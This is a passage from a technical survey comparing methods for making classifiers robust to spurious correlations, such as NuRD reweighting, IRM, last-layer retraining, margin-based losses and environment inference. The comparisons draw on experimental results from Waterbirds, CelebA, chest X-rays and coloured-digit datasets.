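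A harder case used images that placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second picture, which determined the label. When the digit always matched the label in training, accuracy on the worst group was 0%. Training a new last layer on balanced images restored high accuracy if the second picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. Even when retraining worked, it depended on balanced images, which included examples missing from the original training data, where the digit did not match the label.

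Overlap is hard to check when the nuisance is an image, because researchers must trust a network's estimate of $p_{\mathrm{tr}}(y \mid z)$. A more detailed nuisance may also predict the label more accurately, which lowers the effective sample size.

### The wrong nuisance

Reweighting by one nuisance can leave another correlated with the label. Suppose that 90% of cow pictures and 10% of camel pictures carry a watermark, and that within each class the watermark is unrelated to the background. Weighting by background does not change these percentages, so a network can still classify 90% of the weighted pictures correctly from the watermark alone.

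The weights can remove both links if the two nuisances have a common source. Suppose a scanner leaves traces at the edge of an X-ray and inside the lungs. If the lung traces add no information about the diagnosis once the edge is known, making the edge independent of the diagnosis also makes the lung traces independent of it. NuRD relies on this when it uses only the border of an image as the nuisance.

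Puli and colleagues tested whether border width matters on Waterbirds. Widening the border from 14 to 28 pixels on each side increased its share of the picture from 23% to 44%, but NuRD's accuracy hardly changed (81% compared with 83%). This is a weak test, since both borders show the background.

Cropping off the border that contains the nuisance made little difference when Puli and colleagues tried it with ERM. Accuracy under the reversed correlation was 65% on Waterbirds and 39% on the X-rays, compared with 66% and 37% with whole images. Enough of the nuisance remained in the centre for the network to use. Using the border to compute the weights is therefore more useful than deleting it.

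The opposite mistake is to name a nuisance that carries real information about the label. Suppose that in every hospital half the patients are old, and that 30% of old patients and 10% of young ones have pneumonia. Suppose also that a certain shadow on the X-ray is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia, whatever their age. An old patient with the shadow then has an 81% chance of pneumonia, and a young one has a 53% chance. If a researcher names age as the nuisance, the weighted data have a pneumonia rate of 20% at every age, and a model trained on them predicts a 71% chance for both patients. That is too low for the old patient and too high for the young one, and the weighting has no benefit in return, because the link between age and pneumonia was already stable across hospitals. A researcher with data from only one environment cannot detect the mistake.

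### Changes that the method does not allow for

NuRD assumes that only the link between nuisance and label changes. In the earlier Gaussian example, with inputs $x_1 = y - z$ and $x_2 = y + z$ plus noise, the predictor $(x_1 + x_2)/3$ has a mean squared error of 0.33 whatever that link is. If a better sensor removes the nuisance from $x_1$ but not from $x_2$, $p(x \mid y, z)$ changes and $z$ no longer cancels in the sum. When $z$ equals $-2y$ plus its usual noise, the error then rises to 1.28, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring both inputs.

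A change in the label frequencies, $p(y)$, also makes the predicted probabilities wrong, as in the earlier example of the shadow on the lung, but it is easier to correct. Puli and colleagues show that if the new frequencies are known in advance, multiplying the training weights by $p_{\mathrm{te}}(y)/p_{\mathrm{tr}}(y)$ restores NuRD's guarantees, where $p_{\mathrm{te}}$ is the test distribution. A new hospital may not know these frequencies.

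### Inaccurate weights, penalties and generated images

Badly calibrated weights can even reverse the correlation. If 90% of animals stand on their usual ground but the network's estimate of $p_{\mathrm{tr}}(y \mid z)$ for them is 99%, animals on unusual ground make up 92% of the weighted data. If the estimate is 70%, the weights correct too little, and animals on their usual ground still make up 79%. Puli and colleagues suggest using training losses that improve calibration, or averaging several networks.

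Weighting also amplifies label errors. A cow on grass mislabelled as a camel looks like an exception. If $p$ is 0.99 and 1% of the labels are wrong at random, such errors are as common as correctly labelled exceptions, so half of the apparent exceptions are errors. Since the apparent exceptions carry half the total weight, an error rate of 1% in the original data becomes about 25% in the weighted data.

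Methods that have no record of the nuisance have a similar problem, because many of them treat the examples a first network gets wrong as the exceptions. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out that these also include mislabelled examples. Earlier tests of robustness to label noise used clean data for the final round of training, and the methods' benefits shrink substantially when the noise affects every stage.

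NuRD's penalty can also be too strong. A representation with no information satisfies it perfectly, so a large $\lambda$ may push training towards that solution. With $\lambda = 5$ instead of 1, some runs on Waterbirds and on a Gaussian problem fell to about 50% accuracy, which is chance, or still had a large penalty at the end. After Puli and colleagues excluded runs with a high loss on held-out training data, average accuracy was 76% on Waterbirds, below the 83% at $\lambda = 1$, and 61% on the Gaussian problem, slightly above the earlier 58%. They recommend the largest $\lambda$ at which training remains stable across random starting points and the model still predicts better than one that ignores the input, both of which can be checked without test data.

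The variant of NuRD that generates images did worse than the one that reweights real images. On Waterbirds, where the generator had only about 3,000 training images, classifiers trained on its output did no better than chance on real photographs. On the X-rays, the classifier trained on generated images was 90% accurate on held-out generated images but only 41% accurate on real ones, where reweighting reached 61%. It had evidently learned properties of the generated images that real X-rays lack. Puli and colleagues also suspect that changing the nuisance given to the generator sometimes hardly changed the image. These generators dated from 2021 and were trained on small datasets. The more recent method of painting new backgrounds around real birds avoids part of the problem by keeping the bird's original pixels.

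### Networks that stop responding to the weights

Even exact weights on the training examples may have little effect on a large network if it fits every example. Weights matter most when a model cannot fit them all and has to accept more error on some examples to reduce it on others.

The usual loss makes this precise. Let $m$ be an example's margin, the amount by which the score favours the correct class. When $m$ is large, the logistic loss is about $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

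$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}.$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by 5.5. Once the network classifies every example correctly, further training keeps increasing the margins, so a shift of 5.5 matters less. For linear models, the direction of the classifier approaches the max-margin solution, which depends only on where the examples lie, so it is the same for all positive weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops the theory for neural networks that can separate the training classes.

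Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, demonstrated the effect by training a network to distinguish cats from dogs with class weights in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, they no longer did for most ratios. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 weightings led to the same answer, similar to the 78% agreement among runs with the same weights but different random starting points.

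Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, weighted each combination of label and nuisance instead. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the label was whether the person is blond, the nuisance was the person's sex, and blond men made up about 1% of the data. The smallest network had an error of 25.6% on the worst group, while networks large enough to fit every training example had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fitted every training example. Average error fell with size on both datasets, so selecting a model by average error would have favoured a large one that did worse on the worst group.

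Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorise. One of their simulations had 3,000 examples and an almost noise-free shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time. A classifier based on the shortcut has to memorise the 300 exceptions. The stable features were noisy, so even the best classifier based on them misclassifies about 16% of examples and would have to memorise about 480. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, so the max-margin solution tends to favour the shortcut. When the shortcut agreed with the label only half the time, the large models no longer did worse than the small ones on the worst group.

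Ordinary training often stops long before these limits apply. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of extreme weights on a language model settled only after more than 100 passes through the data, whereas researchers usually fine-tune that model for three or four. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained only the last layer of several networks in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, and it had not reached the max-margin solution even after ten times the usual number of steps. The theory therefore explains the direction in which training moves, but the damage in a particular case depends on when training stops.

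### Shortcuts despite a perfect stable feature

The stable features in the simulation above were noisy, but a model can rely on the shortcut even when a stable feature determines the label exactly. Puli and colleagues showed this in their later paper on gradients and cross-entropy, using an example with 300 coordinates. The model was right on about 90% of test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label but only about 30% of the others, and training for 50,000 passes did not fix this.

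The proof shows why a classifier can easily memorise the exceptions. Adding one exception's 298 noise coordinates to the classifier's weights raises that exception's margin by about 298, but typically moves any other example's margin by only about 17 in either direction. The theorem requires exceptions to be rare (fewer than one in ten), the shortcut's values to be large, and the number of coordinates to be high enough relative to the number of exceptions. There can still be fewer coordinates than training examples, so the risk is not limited to very large models. Reweighting does not help in the limit, because the max-margin solution stays the same.

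This result depends on the noise and the scale of the shortcut. Li analyses a model with no noise coordinates, in which one stable feature and one shortcut have equal size. If the stable feature is perfect, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights gives the shortcut some weight, but always less than it gives the stable feature, so the classifier makes no errors in any environment. If the stable feature is noisy, the classifier switches to the shortcut once the shortcut is more reliable on average in the training data.

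### Remedies for large networks

#### Subsampling

If examples are discarded until all combinations of label and nuisance are equally common, the network has to fit a different set of examples. In the simulation of Sagawa and colleagues, the balanced subset would have 600 examples. A classifier based on the shortcut would have to memorise 300 of them, but one based on the stable features only about 95. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had an error of 15.1% on the worst group, ten points lower than that of the best weighted network trained on all the data. The average errors were almost the same (11.1% and 11.3%).

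Subsampling requires a nuisance with few values, because there is no way to balance groups that each contain one image. Subsampling also makes overfitting more likely when the smallest group has very few examples.

#### Regularisation and other losses

Penalising large network weights stops the margins from growing without limit, so the example weights keep some influence. Byrd and Lipton confirmed this for L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the network's weights. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, had no such effect. However, the influence of the example weights depends on the strength of the regularisation, and there is no obvious rule for choosing that strength.

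*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes changing the loss instead. If the loss falls as $m^{-\alpha}$ for large margins $m$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, weighting an example by $w$ has the same effect as dividing its margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$. Unlike a fixed shift, a fixed factor matters just as much when the margins are large.

#### Retraining the last layer

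An ordinary network often learns the stable features anyway, so Kirichenko and colleagues keep everything except its last layer and train a new one on a small set in which all combinations of label and nuisance are equally common. The table compares accuracy on the worst group. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a shortcut for recognising contradictions.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
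|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

The new last layer does about as well as group DRO on the two image tasks, although it needs nuisance labels only for a small validation set and takes minutes to train. Subsampling is nearly as good on images but improves on ERM by only three points on text.

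Later work found limits to retraining the last layer. Hill and colleagues varied the balance of both the original training data and the data used for retraining. Retraining gave significant gains only when the second set was better balanced than the first. They also found that two methods that seemed to work without nuisance labels succeeded mainly because they balanced the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong. Retraining therefore takes little compute, but it still needs balanced data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can raise accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

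#### Controlling the margins

If a stable feature determines the label, a classifier that uses only this feature can give every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that in their linear example, with more examples than coordinates, no other linear classifier can do so. They therefore propose several losses that discourage unequal margins. One adds the squared score to the logistic loss:

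$$\ell(y f(x)) + \lambda f(x)^2.$$

This loss is smallest at one finite margin, which is the same for every example. A model that relies on the shortcut tends to have larger margins on examples where the shortcut is right than on those where it is wrong, and the penalty works against that difference.

Training with this loss doesn't require nuisance labels. When the researchers used these labels only to choose the settings, the squared-score penalty raised accuracy on the worst group from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA. When they used no nuisance labels at all, the penalty raised it from 69.1% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 57.5% to 70.3% on CelebA. These are averages over only two runs, but all four losses they tested beat ERM on both datasets and on a third dataset of online comments.

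Part of the improvement over ERM depends on how carefully researchers tune ERM. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and weight decay could shift ERM's accuracy on the worst group by more than 20 points. This may explain why their tuned ERM reached 72.8% on that dataset, while Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM reached 46.9%.

On Waterbirds, margin control still scores well below the roughly 90% that methods with balanced data reach, so a record of the nuisance is still valuable when available. The argument for equal margins also relies on the stable feature determining the label. It does not apply to the original Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are wrong, because a classifier that uses only the digit has a negative margin on the mislabelled examples.

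## How do the assumptions differ, and can one kind of knowledge replace the other?

IRM needs a record of which source each training example came from, while NuRD needs the value of the nuisance. They also differ in what they assume stays the same across environments. The methods in the table that simulate or edit data need someone who can change the nuisance without making the label wrong.

| | IRM | NuRD | Simulated or edited data |
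|---|---|---|---|
| Known for each training example | Its source | Its nuisance value | How to change the nuisance |
| Sources of data | At least two, often many more | One | One, or none with a simulator |
| Must stay fixed | The average label given the stable features | The label frequencies, and the input given label and nuisance | The input given label and nuisance, which the simulator or editor must reproduce |
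| May change | The distribution of the inputs, including the stable features | How the nuisance depends on the label | The same, and the range of the nuisance if the simulation is wide enough |
| Must vary in training | The nuisance's link to the label, between sources | The nuisance within each label, so that every combination occurs | Nothing, because the method creates the variation |
| Needed for a prediction | The input | The input | The input |

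None of these methods needs the nuisance at prediction time, but having it can help. Puli and colleagues show that the input and the nuisance together form the best possible uncorrelating representation. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the inputs are $y - z$ and $y + z$ plus noise, a predictor that also receives $z$ can achieve a mean squared error of 0.27 in every environment. Without $z$, the safe predictor $(x_1 + x_2)/3$ has an error of 0.33.

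### One task, two collections

Two collections of coloured digits, A and B, are built like the training environments of Colored MNIST. Each image is labelled 1 or 0. The digit matches the label 75% of the time, where high digits (5–9) match label 1 and low digits match label 0. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in A and 80% in B, where red matches label 1 and green matches label 0. Among images with the same label, colour and digit are unrelated.

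A researcher who knows the collections can compare how often similar images have label 1 in each.

| What the representation shows | Share with label 1, collection A | Share with label 1, collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 90% | 80% |
| High digit and red | 96% | 92% |
| High digit and green | 25% | 43% |
| High digit | 75% | 75% |

Only the digit relates to the label in the same way in both collections, so IRM keeps the digit and drops the colour.

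A researcher who has recorded the colours can use collection A alone. NuRD's weight is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, when colour matches the label and 0.5/0.1 = 5 when it does not. For 1,000 images this gives:

| Digit matches label | Colour matches label | Images | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 675 | 375 |
| Yes | No | 75 | 375 |
| No | Yes | 225 | 125 |
| No | No | 25 | 125 |

In the weighted data, colour predicts the label correctly for 500 of the 1,000 images and the digit does so for 750. A high digit has label 1 with probability 0.75 whether it is red or green. Both methods therefore produce the same predictor, which uses only the digit and predicts the label with 75% confidence.

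They agree partly because labels and digits are equally common in both collections. Arjovsky and colleagues note that, for the same reason, methods that match the representation within each label could also solve Colored MNIST.

Suppose a third collection has 80% high digits instead of 50%, and the labels still match the digits 75% of the time. A high digit still has label 1 with probability 0.75, as IRM requires. But 92% of the images labelled 1 now show a high digit, up from 75%, so the distribution of the input given the label and nuisance has changed. NuRD's theory no longer applies, although its predictor remains correct in this example.

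Suppose instead that someone selects images by label so that 80% have label 1. The mix of images within each label stays the same, but a high digit now has label 1 with probability 0.92. If this collection is one of the training environments, the digit fails IRM's test. NuRD then needs its correction for new label frequencies.

### Changing the example

Small changes to the two original collections can defeat one method, the other, or both.

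| Change | Comparing collections | Reweighting by colour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour matches the label 85% of the time in both | Fails | Works |
| Nobody records which collection an image came from | Fails | Works |
| Nobody records the colour | Works | Fails |
| Colour always matches the label in A, and 80% of the time in B | Works | Fails on A alone, works on A and B together |
| Colour always matches the label in both | Fails | Fails |

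When the colour rates are equal, the two collections have the same distribution, so comparing them reveals no more than comparing two random halves of one dataset. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) explicitly requires that the relation to the label vary between environments when a spurious feature is included. Reweighting still works when the rates are equal, with weights of about 0.59 and 3.3.

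Nearly equal rates are also hard to tell apart. The difference between 90% and 80% reaches two standard errors with about 100 images per collection, but the difference between 86% and 84% needs about 2,500.

Even if nobody has recorded the colour, it is easy to recover from the image. Puli and colleagues used the most intense pixel as the nuisance in their version of the task. A nuisance is harder to recover when nobody has noticed it, as with the inverted X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department.

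If colour always matches the label in A, A has no exceptions to reweight. B does have exceptions, and images with the same label and colour have the same distribution in both collections, so NuRD can pool the two and use B's exceptions without knowing which images came from B. If colour matches the label everywhere, colour is a perfect and apparently stable predictor for IRM, and NuRD gives every image the same weight. Separating colour from digit then requires new images or some other knowledge about the task.

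### How the two conditions are related

If the label and the representation $r$ are jointly independent of the nuisance under the randomised distribution, as NuRD's penalty requires, then $r$ also meets IRM's condition in every member of the nuisance-varying family. For such a representation $p(r \mid y, z)$ equals $p(r \mid y)$, so in any environment $D$:

$$p_D(y, r) = \sum_z p(y)\, p_D(z \mid y)\, p(r \mid y, z) = p(y)\, p(r \mid y) \sum_z p_D(z \mid y) = p(y)\, p(r \mid y).$$

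The last expression does not contain $D$. Dividing by $p(r)$ shows that $p(y \mid r)$ is the same in every environment, so one classifier is optimal in all of them.

A representation can meet IRM's condition and still be penalised by NuRD. If an animal's shape determines the label exactly, a representation that contains both shape and background meets IRM's condition, because the best classifier can ignore the background in every environment. NuRD still penalises this representation because it contains the background.

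IRM therefore searches a larger set of representations. With too few environments, this set includes misleading ones, such as the earlier combination of greenness and wetness that looked stable in two countries. If greenness and wetness are the recorded nuisances, NuRD's penalty excludes every informative combination of them.

#### Uncorrelating representations that contain the nuisance

The weaker uncorrelating condition, $y \perp z \mid r$ under the randomised distribution, does not imply IRM's condition. Let $r$ contain both the digit and the colour. Since $r$ already determines the colour, the colour gives no further information about the label, so $r$ is uncorrelating. But $r$ violates IRM's condition because the best classifier on $r$ depends on the environment. A high green digit has label 1 with probability 0.25 in collection A and 0.43 in collection B.

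NuRD can still use this representation safely because its classifier, fitted to the randomised data, ignores the colour and gives every high digit a probability of 0.75. IRM requires the best classifier on a representation to be the same in every environment, whereas the uncorrelating condition only ensures that NuRD's classifier is never worse than ignoring the input.

The difference matters in the earlier example of fog that hides the animal. A representation that records the animal when it is visible and "fog" otherwise is uncorrelating, but NuRD's joint penalty rules it out. If cows make up 80% of the foggy pictures in one country and 90% in another, IRM also rules it out, because the probability of a cow given "fog" differs between the countries. The classifier fitted to randomised data identifies every visible animal and gives "cow" a probability of 1/2 in fog in every country.

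### Can a recorded nuisance replace a second collection?

Puli and colleagues explain why treating each value of the nuisance as an environment fails. For Colored MNIST, this would make one environment of red images and one of green images. No image belongs to both, so a model can tell the environments apart and learn a separate rule for each.

This can fail badly, as in collection A. The table gives the share of images with label 1, which is also what the best ordinary predictor outputs.

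| | Red environment | Green environment |
|---|---|---|
| High digit | 96% | 25% |
| Low digit | 75% | 4% |

IRM's condition compares the environments only at outputs that occur in both. This predictor's four outputs are all different, so none occurs in both environments and the predictor satisfies the condition, even though it relies on the colour shortcut. A predictor that uses only the digit, the stable feature, fails because high digits have label 1 in 96% of red images and 25% of green ones. V-REx does not help, because the ordinary predictor has the same error in both environments.

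Penalties that match the representation within each label do work with these two groups, because the digit has the same distribution in red and green images with the same label. But they need several images of each label in every group. If the nuisance is the border of a photograph, almost every group contains a single image, so there are no distributions to match. Group DRO would then encourage the model to memorise the images.

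#### Grouping by agreement

A better division uses the label as well as the nuisance. One group contains the images whose colour matches the label, and the other contains the rest. Colour then predicts the label correctly for every image in the first group and none in the second, while the digit predicts it correctly 75% of the time in both. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) proves that this division violates IRM's condition as much as possible for a representation that uses only the spurious feature. The division separates colour from digit more clearly than the original collections do, because colour's accuracy differs by only ten percentage points between those collections.

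One could group images by the label probabilities that a network predicts from their borders, because a border image cannot simply match or fail to match a label. Puli and colleagues suggest a similar grouping for subsampling but have not tested it.

#### Building environments by reweighting

Randomised data have a different link between nuisance and label from the original data, so they can serve as another environment. Puli and colleagues propose this as a direction for future work. The same idea can produce any link $q(z \mid y)$ by giving each example the weight

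$$\frac{q(z \mid y)}{p_{\mathrm{tr}}(z \mid y)}.$$

In collection A, giving a weight of 0.56 to examples whose colour matches the label and 5 to the rest creates an environment in which colour matches the label half the time. Weights of 0.11 and 9 create one in which it matches 10% of the time. IRM could then compare these environments with the original data.

Such a comparison can also reveal features that mix label and nuisance. When the earlier feature "cow or grass" is 1, the picture shows a cow with probability 0.67 if animal and background are independent, but 0.91 if 90% of animals appear on their usual background. IRM would reject this feature, so the constructed environments might replace NuRD's critic.

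A recorded nuisance can therefore replace a second collection, provided that $p(x \mid y, z)$ stays fixed and the training data contain exceptions to the usual pairing of label and nuisance. Reweighting adds no new pictures, however, and it reduces the effective sample size. When collection A is reweighted so that colour matches the label only 10% of the time, the effective sample is about 12% of the original.

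### Can several collections reveal the nuisance?

IRM does not require the nuisance to be named, but it does not identify it either. With stronger assumptions, differences between collections can reveal what to adjust for. *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to medical cohorts, the groups of patients enrolled in different studies.

The motivating example is Alzheimer's disease. Brain scans and memory tests reflect age as well as disease, so a model trained on a study of older patients and younger healthy volunteers may use signs of age as evidence of disease. Removing everything related to age would discard useful information, because a doctor needs to know how much memory loss is normal at a given age.

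Zhu and colleagues instead find the directions in the data along which patients with the same disease state differ between cohorts. They then condition on these directions, so a measurement is evidence only relative to them. A simple calculation in the paper shows the benefit. Let disease $S$ and background $B$ each be −1 or 1, and let a measurement equal $S + B$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If $B$ matches $S$ in 90% of one cohort and 10% of another, predicting $S$ from $B$ alone gives an error of 10% in the first and 90% in the second. Subtracting $B$ from the measurement and taking the sign gives an error of about 2.3% in both.

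The method needs at least three cohorts with different enrolment, but nobody has to identify the background variable. It also assumes that the data can be expressed in coordinates where each disease state has a normal distribution whose covariance is the same in every cohort. In simulations where these coordinates were known and enrolment was reversed, conditioning raised the AUC for disease state from 0.043 to 0.883 in one setting and from 0.265 to 0.825 in another. Conditioning on random directions did not help. On real intensive-care data, where the coordinates had to be learned, the full method improved the AUC for predicting deaths by only about 0.035 over ERM when transferred between two databases.

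### When neither kind of knowledge is available

Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nuisances via Negativa* that labels and inputs from a single source are not enough on their own to guarantee better-than-chance accuracy in every environment. For any learning algorithm, there is a nuisance-varying family in which the predictor fitted to randomised data is 90% accurate in every environment, but the algorithm's own predictor is no better than chance in at least one. For example, if two features each match the label 90% of the time, the training data can be identical whichever of them is stable.

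#### Inferring environments from a biased model

Creager and colleagues try to recover missing environment labels from the mistakes of an ordinary model. Their method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), has three steps:

1. Train a reference model with ERM and keep it fixed.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two groups, and adjust these probabilities to make IRM's penalty on the reference model as large as possible.
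3. Train a new model with an invariant learning method, using the two groups as environments.

If the reference model relies only on colour, the ideal groups are the images whose colour matches the label and those whose colour does not. EIIL can therefore give IRM better environments than the original ones. If the reference model also uses the digit, the groups may still be useful, but the theory no longer guarantees that they are the best division.

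EIIL assumes that ordinary training picks up the unstable feature. Lin and colleagues tested what happens when this is wrong. Pooling the two collections of coloured digits from the earlier example gives data in which the digit matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 85% of the time. The same pooled data could come from two collections in which colour is stable, matching the label 85% of the time in both, and the digit is spurious, matching it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

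The researchers built both versions. In each test set, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Knows the collections | Test accuracy, digit stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM given only the stable feature | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL matched IRM when colour was spurious, but removed the wrong feature when colour was stable. Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is general, since for any pooled distribution, another process can produce the same data with different stable features. NuRD could also remove the wrong feature if a researcher named colour as the nuisance in the second version. After weighting, only the digit would predict the label, and it gives the right label for 10% of the test images. Researchers can use the data to correct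 such a guess only if they have a record of which collection each image came from.

#### Using dates, places and other side information

Many datasets include information that can help to recover environment labels, such as the date of a photograph. ZIN, a method by Lin and colleagues, learns to divide examples into environments using only this side information. It chooses the division that maximises an invariance penalty, while the predictor is trained to keep that penalty low.

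For this to work, the side information must add nothing about the label once the stable features are known, or those features will look unstable too. It must also vary enough to expose every spurious feature. The label itself fails the first condition. If all images labelled 1 are in one group and all those labelled 0 are in the other, every feature that doesn't predict the label perfectly will look unstable.

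In one experiment, the task was to recognise smiles in portraits, with gender as the shortcut. The table shows accuracy in the worst test environment.

| Method | Information used | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 47.6% |
| ZIN | One other attribute | 47.6% |
| ZIN | Four other attributes | 63.5% |
| ZIN | Seven other attributes, such as age and glasses | 67.3% |
| IRM | Environments based on gender | 75.0% |

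The side information recovered much of the benefit of knowing the gender, but only when there was enough of it.

Another task was to identify land cover types in Africa after training on satellite data from elsewhere. ZIN was 66.1% accurate with location as side information and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score for climate to the fact that it violates the first condition, since climate itself helps to predict land cover. EIIL reached 64.8% with no side information, so ZIN with poorly chosen side information can do worse than a method that uses none.

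Newer methods for discovering environments still make a similar assumption. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) assumes that some representation has the same relation to the label in every environment, although its formal guarantees do not depend on this assumption.

#### Destroying the stable feature

A researcher who cannot name the nuisance may still know something about the stable feature. For example, a bird's shape depends on how the parts of the picture fit together. Puli and colleagues use this knowledge to make "semantic corruptions", which are changes to the input that remove the stable feature but keep the nuisance. If a network can still predict the label from the corrupted input, it must be using the nuisance.

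One corruption cuts the picture into small squares and shuffles them, which destroys the shape of a bird but leaves the colours and textures of water or forest. Shuffling can work perfectly in a simple case. Suppose the input is three numbers, two equal to $z$ and one equal to $-z$, and the label is the position of $-z$. Shuffling the numbers hides the label, but $z$ can still be recovered from their product, $-z^3$.

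NuRD can then use the corrupted input $T(x)$ instead of a recorded nuisance, which changes the weight to

$$\frac{p(y)}{p_{\mathrm{tr}}(y \mid T(x))}.$$

The result is close to the true randomised distribution $p_\perp$ if the corrupted input predicts the label in nearly the same way as the nuisance does. Let $\epsilon$ be the root-mean-square difference between $p_{\mathrm{tr}}(y \mid T(x))$ and $p_{\mathrm{tr}}(y \mid z)$, averaged over $p_\perp$, and let $m$ bound the root-mean-square size of $1/p_{\mathrm{tr}}(y \mid T(x))$. If $p_T$ is the distribution that the new weights produce, then

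$$\| p_\perp(y, x) - p_T(y, x) \|_1 \le m\epsilon.$$

The coloured digits illustrate the extreme cases. If the corruption removes the digit and keeps the colour, $\epsilon$ is zero and the weights equal NuRD's. If it removes both, every image has the same weight and training is identical to ERM. If it removes neither, the weights cancel the digit's link to the label as well as the colour's, so the weighted data contain no useful signal.

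Puli and colleagues tested several corruptions on Waterbirds and on detecting an enlarged heart in X-rays from two hospital collections. As in the earlier tests of NuRD, the test data reversed a 90% link between nuisance and label.

| Source of the weights | Waterbirds, test accuracy | X-rays, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded background or hospital | 87.2% | 81.7% |
| Shuffled squares | 86.9% | 77.0% |
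| Centre of the picture masked | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Low frequencies removed | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Brightest pixels removed | 86.9% | 71.0% |
| Random noise added | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| Random crop | 73.7% | 59.9% |
| No weights (ERM) | 68.0% | 65.3% |

On Waterbirds, three of the corruptions worked about as well as recording the background. On the X-rays, the best corruption closed 82% of the gap between ERM and NuRD with the hospital recorded. Random noise and cropping served as comparisons, and the poor results for cropping show that an arbitrary change to the image is not enough.

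The same approach works for text, but the choice of corruption matters. In natural language inference, a common shortcut is to look for words that the two sentences share. Puli and colleagues used corrupted text to guide a method that gives more weight to examples a biased model gets wrong. On a test designed to expose this shortcut, ERM was 63.6% accurate. Shuffling short runs of words gave 68.4%, close to the 69.3% achieved with recorded nuisances. Hiding the first sentence gave only 65.2%, probably because it also hides which words the sentences share.

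Shuffling can destroy the nuisance in images too. If dogs often appear beside cows, the dog is a nuisance, but shuffling removes its shape along with the cow's, so the weights cannot correct for it. A small beak may fit inside a single square and survive, and the weights then train the model to ignore a useful feature. Validation can help choose the size of the squares, but there is no direct way to measure $\epsilon$ without a record of the nuisance.

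## What do measured comparisons show?

Few experiments test the two families against each other. Puli and colleagues compared NuRD only with ERM, because their tests had a single training environment. The first version of DomainBed, a widely used benchmark for IRM and related methods, included no method that uses a recorded nuisance. Two papers from 2023 compare the two families directly, one on detecting unfamiliar objects and the other on wildlife photographs, tissue samples and birdsong.

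### Detecting unfamiliar objects

A classifier trained to distinguish two types of bird will label any picture as one of them, even a picture of a boat. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag such pictures, often by checking the classifier's confidence. Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, study unfamiliar objects on familiar backgrounds. A classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water may be just as confident about a boat on water. In their experiments, detectors that relied on the classifier's output got worse as the link between background and label grew stronger, and some did no better than chance.

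Their remedy comes from NuRD. They train the classifier with NuRD's weights for detectors that use its output, and add NuRD's joint independence penalty for detectors that use its internal representation. The table compares the weights alone with other training methods on Waterbirds. The AUC here is the probability that the detector gives a higher anomaly score to a random picture without a bird than to a random picture of a bird.

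| Training method | AUC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, earlier study | 0.810 | 0.022 |
| IRM | 0.813 | 0.026 |
| Risk extrapolation | 0.813 | 0.025 |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.811 | 0.031 |
| Domain-adversarial within each class | 0.821 | 0.018 |
| Group DRO | 0.829 | 0.023 |
| ERM, new run | 0.821 | 0.016 |
| NuRD's weights | 0.869 | 0.016 |

The weights beat the new run of ERM by about two standard errors of the difference, but they beat group DRO by only about 1.4. Each figure averages only four runs. The first six rows appear to come from an earlier study by Ming, Yin and Li. Zhang and Ranganath found that results on Waterbirds depend on the random seed used to build the dataset.

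A bigger problem is that the earlier study put all pictures with water in one environment and all pictures with land in another. IRM cannot detect a shortcut from such a division, as the previous section explained. Domain-adversarial training removes information about the bird along with the background, because the background predicts the bird in the original data. Group DRO varies the mixture of land and water pictures but not how often each bird appears on each background. The experiment therefore shows that a record of the background is more useful for computing weights than as an environment label. It does not show how IRM would do with two collections in which the link between bird and background differs.

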